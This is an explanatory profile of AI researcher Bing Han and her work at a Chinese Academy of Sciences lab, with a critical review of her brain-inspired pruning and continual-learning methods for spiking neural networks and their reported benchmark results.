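# Bing Han: career and research at the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab, Chinese Academy of Sciences

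## Education, laboratory and publication record

Bing Han is an artificial intelligence researcher in Beijing. She works mostly on neural networks that change their own structure while they learn, growing and losing connections much as a child's brain does. She has done her doctoral research at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), in Yi Zeng's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab. Her closest collaborator is Feifei Zhao, an associate professor there.

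Han has thirteen works from 2022 to January 2026 and is first author of seven. Six of those seven deal with brain-inspired networks, and the seventh, from 2025, is about keeping language models safe after further training for a particular task. Two of the papers she co-authored set out the lab's proposals for AI with a model of itself and for humans and AI shaping their values together. On her profile page at BrainCog Lab, the group's online name, Han describes her goal as networks that "learn efficiently and develop adaptively like babies".

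### Four ideas behind the papers

In most artificial neural networks, a unit passes a continuous number to the next layer. A unit in a **spiking neural network** either sends a pulse (1) or stays silent (0) at each of several time steps. *Similarity-based Context Aware Continual Learning for Spiking Neural Networks* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a common type of spiking unit, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It adds up the weighted pulses it receives, lets the total drain away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The standard training method follows slopes, but the jump from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so researchers use the slope of a smooth curve instead, called a "surrogate gradient", during training.

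Spiking networks appeal partly for biological reasons and partly because they can use less energy. When inputs are only 0 or 1, the network can add weights, while an ordinary network has to multiply and then add. *Continual learning of multiple cognitive functions with a brain-inspired temporal development mechanism* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts one addition at 0.9 picojoules and one multiply-and-add at 4.6. But the additions recur at every time step, so over four steps the spiking network uses 3.6 picojoules to the ordinary network's 4.6, a saving of only about a fifth. The comparison is based on a widely used model of energy use, not on hardware measurements.

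Pruning means removing connections or whole units from a network to make it smaller. Engineers commonly train a large network first, cut what seems least important and retrain the rest to recover lost accuracy. *Developmental Plasticity-inspired Adaptive Pruning for Deep Spiking and Artificial Neural Networks* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, DPAP, that prunes the network while it is still learning. The method is based on the human brain, where synapses multiply until the age of two or three and then thin out through childhood and adolescence.

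**Continual learning** means learning tasks one after another while keeping the ability to do the earlier ones. Ordinary training mixes examples from all the tasks, whereas a continual learner gets the new task's examples and few or none of the old ones.

Continual learning usually fails through catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning degrades performance on older tasks (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2026, *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*). Tasks share connections, so training on a second task alters weights that the first one relies on. This happens in spiking networks as well as conventional ones. Han's first published attempt at the problem was *Enhancing Efficient Continual Learning with Dynamic Structure Development of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023). A network that adds units for every new task soon grows too large unless it also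 prunes some.

### Education and present role

Han received a B.Eng. in intelligent science and technology from the University of Science and Technology Beijing in 2021, according to the author note in the October 2024 version of the DPAP paper. The note describes her as a Ph.D. candidate in the lab, supervised by Zeng. Her doctoral university is the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, and her papers list her in its School of Artificial Intelligence.

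The latest evidence of Han's position comes from two papers that list her affiliations as the lab and the university. On 30 January 2026, Han and six co-authors posted a revised version of their language-model paper, *Multi-Level Safety Continual Projection for Fine-Tuned Large Language Models without Retraining* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). On 31 January, *National Science Review* published the continual-learning paper by Han and colleagues. Neither paper gives her degree or job title, and her BrainCog Lab profile doesn't either.

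Han's last recorded status is therefore doctoral candidate, as of October 2024, and no source shows that she has received a doctorate or taken a new post. Her 2026 affiliations would fit either a student or a recent graduate, since authors normally list the institution where they did the work, and the National Science Review paper had been online as a preprint since April 2025. In the language-model paper, Zeng, Feifei Zhao and another co-author, Dongcheng Zhao, also list affiliations with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Han lists neither, so the paper gives no sign that she had moved to either body.

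Her stated interests have lagged behind her publications. Her 2024 author note lists only structural development algorithms for spiking networks. In November 2025, her lab profile described brain development and spiking networks but not language-model safety, although her paper on that subject had been out since August.

### The lab, Zeng and Zhao

The lab dates from June 2013. According to BrainCog Lab's *About the Brain-inspired Cognitive AI Lab*, its main objective is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like ability, based on what is known about natural evolution and human intelligence. Its longer-term aims are a theory of how human intelligence works and evolved, and artificial brains for a "brain-inspired conscious living AI for symbiotic human-AI society". These aims are unusually ambitious for a group whose papers mostly report accuracy on image benchmarks,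 and they help to explain why Han has contributed to papers on selfhood and shared values as well as pruning.

The group uses BrainCog, a community software platform for building spiking neural networks. The lab intends it both for brain-inspired AI and for simulating the brains of different animal species. Zeng, Dongcheng Zhao, Feifei Zhao and others described the platform in a 2022 preprint, which the DPAP paper cites for the way it trains its spiking networks. Most of Han's papers give the lab's name as "Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab", while the lab's website and the January 2026 version of the language-model paper use "Brain-inspired Cognitive AI Lab".

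Zeng is a professor and the lab's director, and he supervises its spiking-network research. BrainCog Lab's *Yi Zeng* also lists him as founding director of the institute's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. He is the corresponding author on at least four of the papers Han leads.

Feifei Zhao received her doctorate from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2019. Her page at BrainCog Lab lists evolutionary and developmental spiking networks, continual learning and social robotics among her interests, and most of Han's publications fall within these areas. Han and colleagues cite three earlier papers by Zhao, from 2017, 2021 and 2022, on pruning networks by the rules of brain development, and they describe such methods as suitable only for shallow networks. This research therefore began before Han finished her first degree. Han's pruning work with Zhao extended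 it to deep networks, both spiking and conventional.

### Who works with Han

Feifei Zhao is second author on all seven papers that Han leads, and at least three of them list the two as equal contributors. Two of these are the DPAP paper and the 2024 paper by Han and colleagues on task similarity. The third, published in National Science Review, presents TD-MCL, a method for learning perception, movement and interaction tasks in sequence. Its preprint, *Continual Learning of Multiple Cognitive Functions with Brain-inspired Temporal Development Mechanism* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), marks Han and Zhao as co-first authors.

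Wenxuan Pan co-wrote four of the seven papers, including TD-MCL and the 2023 conference paper. Guobin Shen, another of Zeng's doctoral candidates according to the DPAP author note, co-wrote three: DPAP, the conference paper and the language-model paper. Of the seven, Yinqian Sun co-wrote only TD-MCL, and Dongcheng Zhao only the language-model paper.

### Papers and venues

The *Bing Han* page on the bibliography site CSAuthors lists 14 items for her from 2022 to 2025. One work on evolutionary search appears twice, as a preprint and as a journal article with nearly the same title, so the list contains 13 distinct works. In the table, "co-author" means that the listing does not show her place in the author order.

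| First public | Paper | Venue | Han's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Collision avoidance for drone swarms | Patterns, 2022 | Third of five |
| 2022 | DPAP | IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence, January 2025 | First, equal with Zhao |
| 2022 | Adaptive sparse structure development with pruning and regeneration | Information Sciences, 2025 | First |
| 2023 | Dynamic structure development (DSD-SNN) | IJCAI 2023 | First |
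| 2023 | Adaptive reorganization of neural pathways (SOR-SNN) | Preprint | First |
| 2023 | Multiscale evolutionary architecture search | IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation, October 2025 | Co-author |
| 2023 | Structure evolution for recurrent spiking networks | Preprint | Co-author |
| 2024 | Similarity-based continual learning (SCA-SNN) | Neural Networks, 2025 | First, equal with Zhao |
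| 2024 | Efficient genetic encoding for spiking networks | Preprint | Co-author |
| 2024 | Brain-inspired and Self-based AI (BriSe AI) | Preprint | Co-author |
| 2025 | Redefining Superalignment (super co-alignment) | Preprint | Co-author |
| 2025 | TD-MCL | National Science Review, January 2026 | First, equal with Zhao |
| 2025 | Multi-level safety projection | Preprint, revised January 2026 | First |

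The 2023 conference paper appeared in the main track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), on pages 2993 to 3001, according to the publisher's page. The reference list in the 2026 paper by Han and colleagues gives volume and page or article numbers for DPAP, the Information Sciences paper and the Neural Networks paper. The venue given for the evolutionary-search article is based on the CSAuthors page *Bing Han*.

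Four of Han's journal articles are dated 2025, but two had been public as preprints since 2022 and a third since 2023, so publication dates are a misleading guide to when she did the work. By first appearance, her work on pruning came first, followed by continual learning from 2023 and language-model safety from 2025.

Two of the co-authored papers are about neither pruning nor continual learning. In the drone paper, Feifei Zhao, Zeng, Han, Hongjian Fang and Zhuoya Zhao applied a reward-modulated spiking network to collision avoidance in a self-organizing swarm. In such a network, a reward signal controls how much each connection changes, so successful behaviour changes the connections more. Feifei Zhao worked on the subject before Han did, and her page at BrainCog Lab lists decision-making by single drones and swarms as the intended application of her research.

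The 2025 article in IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation is about architecture search, the automatic design of a network's layout. An evolutionary algorithm does this by testing a set of candidate designs, keeping the better ones, varying them and testing again. Two preprints Han co-authored, on recurrent networks and on genetic encoding, are also part of this line of work. This work has influenced the research she leads, since TD-MCL uses an evolutionary procedure to choose which parts of an old network to reuse for a new task.

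### Other researchers named Bing Han

Several people publish under this name, and automatically generated profiles combine their work. ML Anthology's *Han, Bing* profile lists 14 publications, the same number as CSAuthors, but only the 2023 IJCAI paper is hers. The others cover speech synthesis, music editing, recommendation systems, portfolio management and object detection.

The namesake most easily confused with her is another Bing Han who also works on spiking neural networks. That Bing Han published two papers on them with Kaushik Roy at the computer-vision conferences CVPR and ECCV in 2020, a year before the CASIA researcher received her bachelor's degree. The CASIA researcher can be identified by her affiliation and her ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers (0000-0003-2424-7086).

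## Removing connections while a network learns

Han and Feifei Zhao released two pruning methods in November 2022. Han and colleagues published the journal version of the better known one, DPAP, online on 24 September 2024, with larger tests than those in the preprint.

DPAP follows the rule "use it or lose it, gradually decay", which Han and colleagues take from developmental neuroscience. In a growing brain, a synapse that carries little activity weakens for some time before it disappears. Dendritic spines, the small protrusions where a neuron receives most of its input, shrink before the synapses disappear, and neurons die only after that.

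Engineers usually train a deep network, prune it and then retrain it, because deep networks are very sensitive to ordinary pruning. Han and colleagues consider this routine biologically implausible. DPAP instead starts with a full-size network with random weights and prunes it after every epoch (one pass through the training data).

### How DPAP chooses what to remove

Each neuron has a spiking trace, a running record of its recent activity. At every time step the old trace shrinks by a fixed factor, and a new pulse adds 1:

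S(t+1) = τ × S(t) + spike, with τ = 0.5

A neuron that fires, rests and fires again (1, 0, 1) has traces of 1, 0.5 and 1.25. One that fires twice and then rests (1, 1, 0) ends with a trace of 0.75. Both neurons fire twice, but the trace gives more weight to recent pulses.

The importance of a synapse depends on the traces of the two neurons it connects:

importance = S_pre × S_post × (S_post − θ)

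Here S_pre is the trace of the sending neuron and S_post is that of the receiving neuron. The threshold θ is the average of the receiving neuron's past activity, so it slides as that activity changes. This is the BCM rule, named after Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro, who proposed it in 1982 to explain how neurons in the visual cortex become selective.

If both traces are 1.25 and the threshold is 1, the importance is 1.25 × 1.25 × 0.25, or about 0.39. If the receiving neuron has been more active in the past and its threshold is 1.5, the last factor becomes −0.25 and the importance about −0.39, because the same current activity is now below normal for that neuron.

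The formula gives a synapse from a completely silent neuron a score of zero, which is higher than the negative score it gives a synapse from a moderately active neuron. The formula alone therefore doesn't produce "use it or lose it", and the removal of idle synapses has to come from the decay in a later step.

For whole neurons, DPAP combines the importance of the synapses with the neuron's own trace. Han and colleagues call this combined measure dendritic spine plasticity.

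Besides its importance score, each synapse and neuron has a survival value that starts out positive. After each epoch, DPAP adds up the importance scores from all the training batches and updates the survival values. A survival value falls gradually while importance stays low, and once it drops below zero, DPAP permanently deletes that synapse or neuron. Two settings, a decay value and a decay rate, control how fast this happens and therefore how small the final network becomes.

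In convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image, DPAP treats each channel (the output of one filter) as a single population and keeps or removes it as a whole. The method also works in conventional networks, where it uses a unit's continuous output instead of the trace.

Han and colleagues support the method with several parallels to the brain, some of them weak. Survival values decline over the eight epochs before a removal, but the method's design makes that almost inevitable. The neurons DPAP removed had only modestly fewer synapses on average than those it kept (272 versus 298). In a more informative test, accuracy fell when they replaced the BCM rule with either of two other learning rules from neuroscience: Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and a rule based on the order in which neurons fire.

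They also found that accuracy peaked when DPAP removed about 60% of a spiking network, and compared this with the loss of roughly half the extra synapses in childhood. The peak appeared in tests on handwritten digits and gestures, where the starting networks were probably larger than necessary. On harder image sets, every level of pruning they reported for spiking networks lowered accuracy.

### Accuracy after pruning

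DPAP's most striking result is on DVS-Gesture, a dataset of 29 people performing 11 gestures, recorded with an event camera, which captures changes in brightness instead of full frames. Han and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. It classified 97.83% of the test samples correctly before pruning, and 98.20% with 81.72% of its weights and 67.20% of its time steps removed.

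This compresses the network heavily without losing accuracy. But the gain of 0.37 percentage points means very little, because it is about one more correct gesture in a test set of only 280 samples. DPAP's best score, 98.56% with 64.03% of the weights removed, reflects a gain of about two correct gestures.

The comparison with rival methods on this dataset is also uneven, because most of the accuracy gap existed before any pruning. Deep R and Grad R, which both rewire connections during training, scored between 81% and 92%, but their unpruned networks reached only 84.12%, almost 14 points below DPAP's unpruned network.

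On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, pruning a larger spiking network lowered its accuracy by 0.27 percentage points with 33.46% of the weights removed and by 0.71 points with 50.80% removed. The network's final accuracy of 93.83% was still higher than Grad R's 92.50%, but Grad R removed 87.96% of the weights and lost only 0.34 points.

These comparisons put DPAP at some disadvantage because it removes whole channels. According to Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse by Rule*, such structured pruning often reduces accuracy more than removing the same share of individual weights. But it leaves a smaller, regular network that ordinary hardware can run efficiently.

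The claim of state-of-the-art results is weakest on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs and the hardest test. Han and colleagues emphasise that DPAP reached 63.35% accuracy, 1.46 points above the next best method. But that method, from *Towards Energy Efficient Spiking Neural Networks* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2024), had removed 64.74% of the weights, compared with 37.76% for DPAP. The table lists results for spiking versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, by the share of weights removed. "ADMM-based" pruning treats sparsity as a constraint in an optimisation problem.

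| Method | Weights removed | Accuracy | Points lost to pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPAP | 22.69% | 63.74% | 2.00 |
| DPAP | 37.76% | 63.35% | 2.39 |
| Grad R | 50.94% | 60.05% | 3.17 |
| DPAP | 51.71% | 60.41% | 5.33 |
| Grad R | 53.65% | 24.62% | 38.60 |
| Shi and colleagues | 64.74% | 61.89% | 1.29 |
| ADMM-based | 70.75% | 59.48% | 3.74 |
| Shi and colleagues | 72.26% | 60.00% | 3.18 |
| ADMM-based | 78.96% | 55.85% | 7.37 |

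With about half the weights removed, DPAP was 0.36 points more accurate than Grad R, but its accuracy had fallen over two points further from its starting level. Grad R's collapse at 53.65% looks more like a failed run than a limit of the method. Shi and colleagues pruned a network by 64.74%, leaving it smaller than any of DPAP's but more accurate than DPAP's smallest. DPAP's higher scores under light pruning are due in good part to its starting network, which reached 65.74% before pruning, while the rivals started at about 63.2%.

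The comparison also omits STDS, a 2022 method that, like DPAP, is inspired by dendritic spines. In the results that Shi and colleagues collected, STDS reached 61.51% accuracy on ImageNet with 2.38 million weights, roughly a fifth of the full network. DPAP was therefore competitive on small tasks when the journal paper appeared, but behind on ImageNet in the trade-off between size and accuracy.

DPAP did better in a conventional network, which is a little surprising for a method built around spikes. A ResNet-50 pruned by 59.63% reached 73.26% accuracy on ImageNet, a loss of 1.00 point, the smallest among the eight methods compared. But Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer's sparse momentum method removed 82% of the weights and lost 1.36 points, a trade-off many engineers would prefer.

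Spiking networks with DPAP also matched the best accuracy of their unpruned versions about 1.4 times faster on average, and a conventional network did so 2.84 times faster on CIFAR-10. These speedups are measured in epochs, so they leave out the time spent computing traces and importance scores.

### Energy estimates

Han and colleagues report that their most heavily pruned gesture network needs 6% of the original's energy. This is a calculation, not a hardware measurement. They multiplied the share of weights that remained by the share of time steps that remained:

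(1 − 0.8172) × (1 − 0.6720) = 0.1828 × 0.3280 ≈ 0.06

The energy of a single addition appears in both networks' totals, so it cancels out. The comparison does not include the number of pulses each network fires. In the preprint, Han and colleagues defined energy even more simply, as the number of parameters left after pruning.

A chip designed for spiking networks uses energy mainly when a pulse crosses a connection, so Shi and colleagues count these crossings, called synaptic operations. A smaller network can need more of them. Grad R's smallest CIFAR-10 network had 0.26 million weights, slightly fewer than the 0.28 million in STDS's smallest, but it needed 41.89 million operations per image, compared with 26.81 million for STDS's.

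The share of weights removed can understate or overstate the savings in computation and energy. Shi and colleagues removed neurons as well as weights, and one of their CIFAR-10 networks kept 19.34% of its weights but needed 91 times fewer operations, compared with the saving of about five times expected from the weight count alone. In *Activation-Energy Pruning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), removing 90% of the weights cut estimated energy by only 44%, and accuracy collapsed. That method tends to remove weights attached to neurons that seldom fire, and these weights used little energy.

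DPAP also favours active connections, so removing weights may well save less energy than the formula implies. The saving from removing time steps is more plausible, since a network that runs for fewer steps does less work at every remaining connection. Confirming either saving would require a measurement on a chip. Shi and colleagues also use estimates, and they acknowledge that their model may not suit all hardware.

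### Regrowth and newer methods

DPAP never restores a connection it has deleted, but its companion method does. *Adaptive Sparse Structure Development with Pruning and Regeneration for Spiking Neural Networks* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which sets an upper and a lower limit on each weight. It widens the limits if the weight keeps reaching them and narrows them if the weight keeps shrinking. After 36 epochs it starts removing the neurons whose incoming weights have the narrowest limits. It continues to monitor the deleted synapses and restores any for which the training signal repeatedly indicates a large change. On N-MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits recorded with an event sensor, the method removed 76.17% of the network without regrowth and scored 99.46%. With regrowth it removed 55.90% and scored 99.49%. The extra 0.03 points is three images in 10,000,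 so regrowth mainly made the network larger. On DVS-Gesture, Han and colleagues report a gain of 1.09 points, from 97.11% for the unpruned network to 98.20%. But an unpruned network with the same layout scored 97.83% in the DPAP paper. The 0.72-point difference between the two unpruned networks is about as large as DPAP's best gain on the dataset, which is another reason to be cautious about small improvements.

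*Improving the Sparse Structure Learning of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), by other researchers, describes a method that starts from a sparse network and removes and regrows connections, adjusting how many it changes according to how compressible the network is. DPAP has to start from the full network, so it saves little in the early epochs.

Newer work also focuses more on the hardware that will run the pruned network. Ye and colleagues developed SpikeNM, which keeps at most a set number of weights in each small block, for example two in every four. Some Nvidia chips can process this pattern faster than scattered gaps. At two in four, which removes at least half the weights, SpikeNM lost no accuracy on most of the datasets they tried. For chips built for spiking networks, however, extreme and irregular sparsity is preferable, according to *Dynamic spatio-temporal pruning for efficient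 spiking neural networks*. The same paper credits Chowdhury and colleagues with earlier work on pruning time steps, so that part of DPAP had precedents.

DPAP's central choice, to prune during training, has held up reasonably well. *From Lightweight CNNs to SpikeNets* (2026) cites evidence that this can balance accuracy and efficiency better than pruning afterwards. *Criticality-Constrained Iterative Pruning for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Networks via Combined Importance Scoring* (2026) lists as one problem that many methods rely on importance scores from the dense network. DPAP should have less of this problem because it recalculates its scores as the network shrinks. But that paper focuses on high accuracy at high sparsity, and DPAP's spiking results on ImageNet stop at 52% of weights removed.

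STDS seems to have influenced later methods more than DPAP has. *NSPDI-SNN* (2025) extends STDS's pruning procedure and uses it as the baseline for tests on gestures and CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues reviewed pruning for spiking networks in November 2025 and described five earlier methods by name, including Grad R and Shi and colleagues' method, but not DPAP.

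## Learning a sequence of tasks without forgetting

Han has led the development of four continual learning methods, each meant to fix a weakness in earlier ones. All four classify images, and the fourth, TD-MCL, also controls simulated bodies and handles simulated objects.

Researchers test continual learning in two main settings. In task-incremental learning, the network is given the task each test image belongs to, so it only has to choose among that task's classes. In class-incremental learning, it isn't given the task and has to choose among all the classes learned so far. After ten tasks of ten classes each, random guessing scores 10% in the first setting and 1% in the second. Han's main results come from the easier, task-incremental setting.

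### Three methods for images

DSD-SNN, the method in *Enhancing Efficient Continual Learning with Dynamic Structure Development of Spiking Neural Networks*, starts with a pool of unused neurons. For each new task, it takes a random share of them in every layer and connects them to neurons trained on earlier tasks, so that the new task can use old features. During training, it prunes new neurons whose incoming connections are weak and returns them to the pool. It then freezes the incoming connections of the remaining neurons so that later tasks can't overwrite them. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, DSD-SNN averaged 77.92% accuracy over ten tasks while using 37.48% of its network's parameters. Without pruning, the network filled up and accuracy fell sharply after six tasks. In the class-incremental setting, DSD-SNN scored 60.47%, using an extra classifier, trained on 2,000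 stored images per task, to identify the task. Two conventional methods in the same comparison, FOSTER and DyTox, scored about 73%.

DSD-SNN's main weakness is that its network grows. Han and colleagues later counted 115.8 million active connections per task on CIFAR-100, about ten times as many as in a standard ResNet-18, so the 37.48% was probably a share of a very large network. *Continual Learning with Neuromorphic Computing* (2024), a survey from outside the lab, also notes that the changing structure makes the method harder to implement.

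In *Adaptive Reorganization of Neural Pathways for Continual Learning with Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), Han, Zhao and colleagues instead kept the network at a fixed size. In their method, SOR-SNN, a second network sets the main network's weights for each task and switches off slightly more than half of its connections. Besides wrong answers, training penalises changes in the weights since the previous task and overlap between the new task's pathway and earlier ones. Because SOR-SNN freezes nothing, learning a new task sometimes improved an old one. SOR-SNN averaged 80.12% accuracy over ten CIFAR-100 tasks. To test self-repair, Han and colleagues deleted connections that only the first of four tasks used, then gave the network that task's images again. The network recovered the task through other connections, and accuracy on the other three changed by at most 1.4 points. The same test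 cut DSD-SNN's average on those three from 68.60% to 16.12%. A May 2026 revision of the paper renames the method ADR-SNN.

The 2024 method, SCA-SNN, is designed to measure how similar tasks are, which SOR-SNN doesn't do. Han wrote the paper with Feifei Zhao, Yang Li, Qingqun Kong, Xianqi Li and Zeng. SCA-SNN runs the new task's images through the neurons of each earlier task and compares the results with stored averages. The closer the match, the fewer neurons it adds and the more it reuses. In one run, the seventh task was close to the third (a distance of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1) and far from the sixth (0.74). SCA-SNN disconnected 18.57% of the third task's neurons from the new task, and 45.46% of the sixth's.

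Han and colleagues report that SCA-SNN scored 85.61% on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, but its class-incremental score was 57.06%, lower than DSD-SNN's. One possible reason is that SCA-SNN stored 2,000 old images in total, while DSD-SNN apparently stored 2,000 for each task. SCA-SNN also went back to freezing the incoming connections of old neurons. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it handles only image classification.

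### The nine tasks in TD-MCL

TD-MCL learns nine tasks in three groups, in an order loosely inspired by infant development. The first group is recognising sketches, cartoons and photographs, with 1,670 to 3,929 images per task.

The second group of tasks involves controlling simulated bodies: reaching with an arm, standing up and moving an object with a finger. These tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of physics simulations. The network receives images and outputs movements. Its score is the average reward it earns, although this is labelled "accuracy" in the papers.

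The third group comes from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, and consists of pressing a button, opening a drawer and using a hammer. Their score is the share of attempts that succeed. In both the second and third groups, the network learns by copying recorded examples rather than by trial and error, which would be much harder. Each body-control task has 47,500 example videos.

The papers describe the task set inconsistently. The preprint's results section includes the finger task, but its methods section has a walking task instead. Both versions list button-pressing as the first of the three object tasks and later call it Task 9. The earlier position fits better, because a module is pruned only when later tasks are learned, and the button module had lost 51.46% of its connections.

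### Adding, linking and pruning modules

For each new task, TD-MCL adds a module, a small spiking network with four blocks of layers in the style of ResNet-18. The first block receives the input. The other three can also receive signals from the modules of earlier tasks, through what Han and colleagues call long-range connections.

An evolutionary search chooses these links. For each block and each earlier task there are six options: three mean "no link", and three are links to different blocks of the old module. The search tries options during training and records how often it has picked each one and how large the error was. If an option has had fewer tries than another but produced a lower error, its score goes up and the other's goes down. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

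new p = softmax(p + γ × (wins − losses))

Suppose all six options start at about 17% and γ is 0.5, the preprint's setting. If one option beats two others that have had more tries, its probability rises to 39%, the two losers fall to 9% each, and the other three fall to 14% each.

The resulting links look sensible. The finger task was linked mainly to the arm and standing tasks, then to sketches and cartoons rather than photographs. Han and colleagues report that about half the possible links stayed unused, and they take this as a sign that the search selects useful modules. But choosing at random would give the same result, because half the options mean "no link".

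While the network learns a new task, TD-MCL also weakens connections inside the old modules. It scores each connection by how active the neurons at both ends are, measured with spiking traces like those in DPAP, and by how likely later tasks are to reuse the module. The aim is to keep connections that score high and shrink the rest, deleting any that reach zero.

The printed formula does the opposite. It subtracts an amount from each weight, and that amount grows with the score:

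V = min(1, n/N) × (1 − e^(−2 × (activity + reuse)))

new weight size = max(0, old size − V × q)

n/N is the progress of training, and 80% of the weights are smaller than q. Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.03, q is 0.05 and n equals N. If the connection's activity and reuse add up to 0.1, V is 0.18 and the weight shrinks to 0.021. If the connection is more active and more widely reused, so that they add up to 1, V is 0.86 and the weight disappears.

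This is probably a misprint, since Han and colleagues report that the method prunes more where activity is low. But the formula is the same in the preprint and the journal version, so anyone who implemented TD-MCL from the text would get the wrong behaviour. The scores seem to matter, since removing the activity score lowered accuracy on ten CIFAR-100 tasks by 11.25 points, and removing the reuse score lowered it by 11.77.

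### Results on the nine tasks

Han and colleagues report that TD-MCL averaged 68.88% on the three visual tasks, 6.15 points above the next best method, SOR-SNN. Elsewhere in the journal version, they give the visual average as 67.10% at the end of the visual stage. If that is the comparable figure, the lead is closer to 4.4 points.

The comparison with rival methods covers only these three tasks because, Han and colleagues explain, most existing methods handle a single type of task. That is a fair reason, but it means there is no evidence that TD-MCL forgets less than its rivals when tasks range from pictures to movement. Learning across that range is the paper's main novelty.

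For the other tasks, they compared TD-MCL with training the same network on one task alone. The gain was largest on the arm task, where TD-MCL scored 70.33% and direct training scored 29.9%. Pruning the directly trained network raised its score to 63.02%, so learning from earlier tasks accounts for perhaps 7 of the 40 points, and pruning for most of the rest.

Extra training may also have contributed. In a separate experiment, the arm task started at 45.28% under TD-MCL and reached 70.47% only after pruning and up to 20 more epochs of training. Han and colleagues don't explain how the 70.33% relates to these two figures. If that result includes the extra epochs, the comparison with direct training is uneven.

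TD-MCL succeeded in 80% of button-pressing attempts, compared with 60% for direct training and 20% for a directly trained network with 40% of its parameters removed. All the reported success rates are multiples of ten, so the test may have had as few as ten attempts. In that case, TD-MCL would have succeeded two more times than direct training.

Performance on the old tasks held up fairly well during pruning. The table shows the figures Han and colleagues report for individual tasks at particular points in the pruning.

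| Task | Parameters kept | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sketches | 60.66% | Essentially none |
| 2. Cartoons | 60.99% | Essentially none |
| 3. Photographs | 61.09% | Essentially none |
| 4. Arm | 79.81% | Up 0.84 points |
| 5. Standing | 79.73% | Down 1.93 points |
| 6. Finger | 77.53% | Essentially none |

Tasks 4, 5 and 7 showed what the papers call slight forgetting at some stage, and Task 8 still succeeded 70% of the time after losing 46.89% of its parameters. Some of these figures predate the final network. The sketch module, for example, eventually lost 53.79% of its connections, more than the table shows.

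A more convincing result appears only in the journal version. After all nine tasks, pruning had shrunk the visual modules to about 39% of their peak size, but average accuracy on the visual tasks had fallen only from 67.10% to 66.03%.

Each task adds a module, so the number of local connections across the whole network rises at first, then falls and levels off. The number of long-range connections keeps increasing. With only nine tasks, it is hard to tell whether pruning would keep up with growth over a much longer sequence.

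### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The journal version adds tests on standard image benchmarks, which allow a comparison of all four of Han's methods. In the table, Tiny-ImageNet is a set of 200 ImageNet classes split into ten tasks. "Connections" is the average number of connections active per task on CIFAR-100, also split into ten tasks, and "energy" is estimated for the same test.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet | Connections | Energy |
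|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSD-SNN | 77.92% | 81.17% | – | 115.8 million | 13.8 mJ |
| SOR-SNN | 80.12% | 86.65% | – | 1.6 million | 1.1 mJ |
| SCA-SNN | 85.61% | 86.45% | 71.92% | 8.4 million | 3.3 mJ |
| TD-MCL | 87.06% | 89.26% | 69.1% | 8.9 million | 3.6 mJ |

TD-MCL is the most accurate of the four on CIFAR-100, and it retains what it has learned. In the 20-task test, its average accuracy on the first ten tasks was 88.41% after the tenth task and 88.81% after the last. Scores are higher with 20 tasks partly because each task then has only five classes.

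TD-MCL's result on Tiny-ImageNet is weaker than the journal version suggests. Han and colleagues present it as the best method, 0.3 points ahead of a conventional method called RDER, but that lead is smaller than the variation between runs. They also leave out SCA-SNN, which had scored 2.8 points higher than TD-MCL on the same benchmark. They include SCA-SNN in their CIFAR-100 comparison, where TD-MCL beats it.

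The energy comparison has the same gap. Han and colleagues describe TD-MCL's 3.6 millijoules as the lowest of all the methods, but SCA-SNN's published estimate was 3.3 millijoules. SOR-SNN's figure, from the 2026 revision, is even lower, although it is about twice what the paper's own formula gives.

The benchmark results also depend on the network being given the task's identity. The journal version gives scores for rival methods that match the task-incremental scores in the SCA-SNN paper, and it reports no class-incremental result for TD-MCL. It is therefore unclear how well TD-MCL would perform if it had to infer which module to use.

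### Replay, regularisation and freezing

Han and colleagues emphasise that TD-MCL does not use the three usual defences against forgetting: replay, which retrains on stored examples from old tasks; regularisation, which in this field usually penalises changes to weights that old tasks rely on; and freezing, which locks those weights. The publisher, Science China Press, repeats the claim in its news release, *Let AI grow like the brain*.

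It is accurate in a narrow sense. The main results don't use stored examples. Pruning does shrink the old modules' weights, and the shrinking rule has the same form as the L1 penalty, a common regularisation technique, but it doesn't hold weights near their old values as the usual methods do.

The main protection for old tasks is probably just that each has its own module. New learning goes largely into new weights, and if the task is known, the network can use the right module. DSD-SNN separates tasks in a similar way, and the journal version classes both as "expansion" methods. TD-MCL's main advance over DSD-SNN is that it can keep compressing old modules after they have learned their tasks, with little loss of accuracy.

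Sketch recognition rose from 75.64% to 78.22% after pruning and further training, and the arm task improved by about 25 points. This shows that the pruned modules could still learn, but it isn't evidence for the claim, because the extra training needs the old tasks' data, which a system without replay wouldn't have.

TD-MCL has no known independent replication. *Continual Learning with Neuromorphic Computing* describes DSD-SNN and SOR-SNN, but it came out before TD-MCL.

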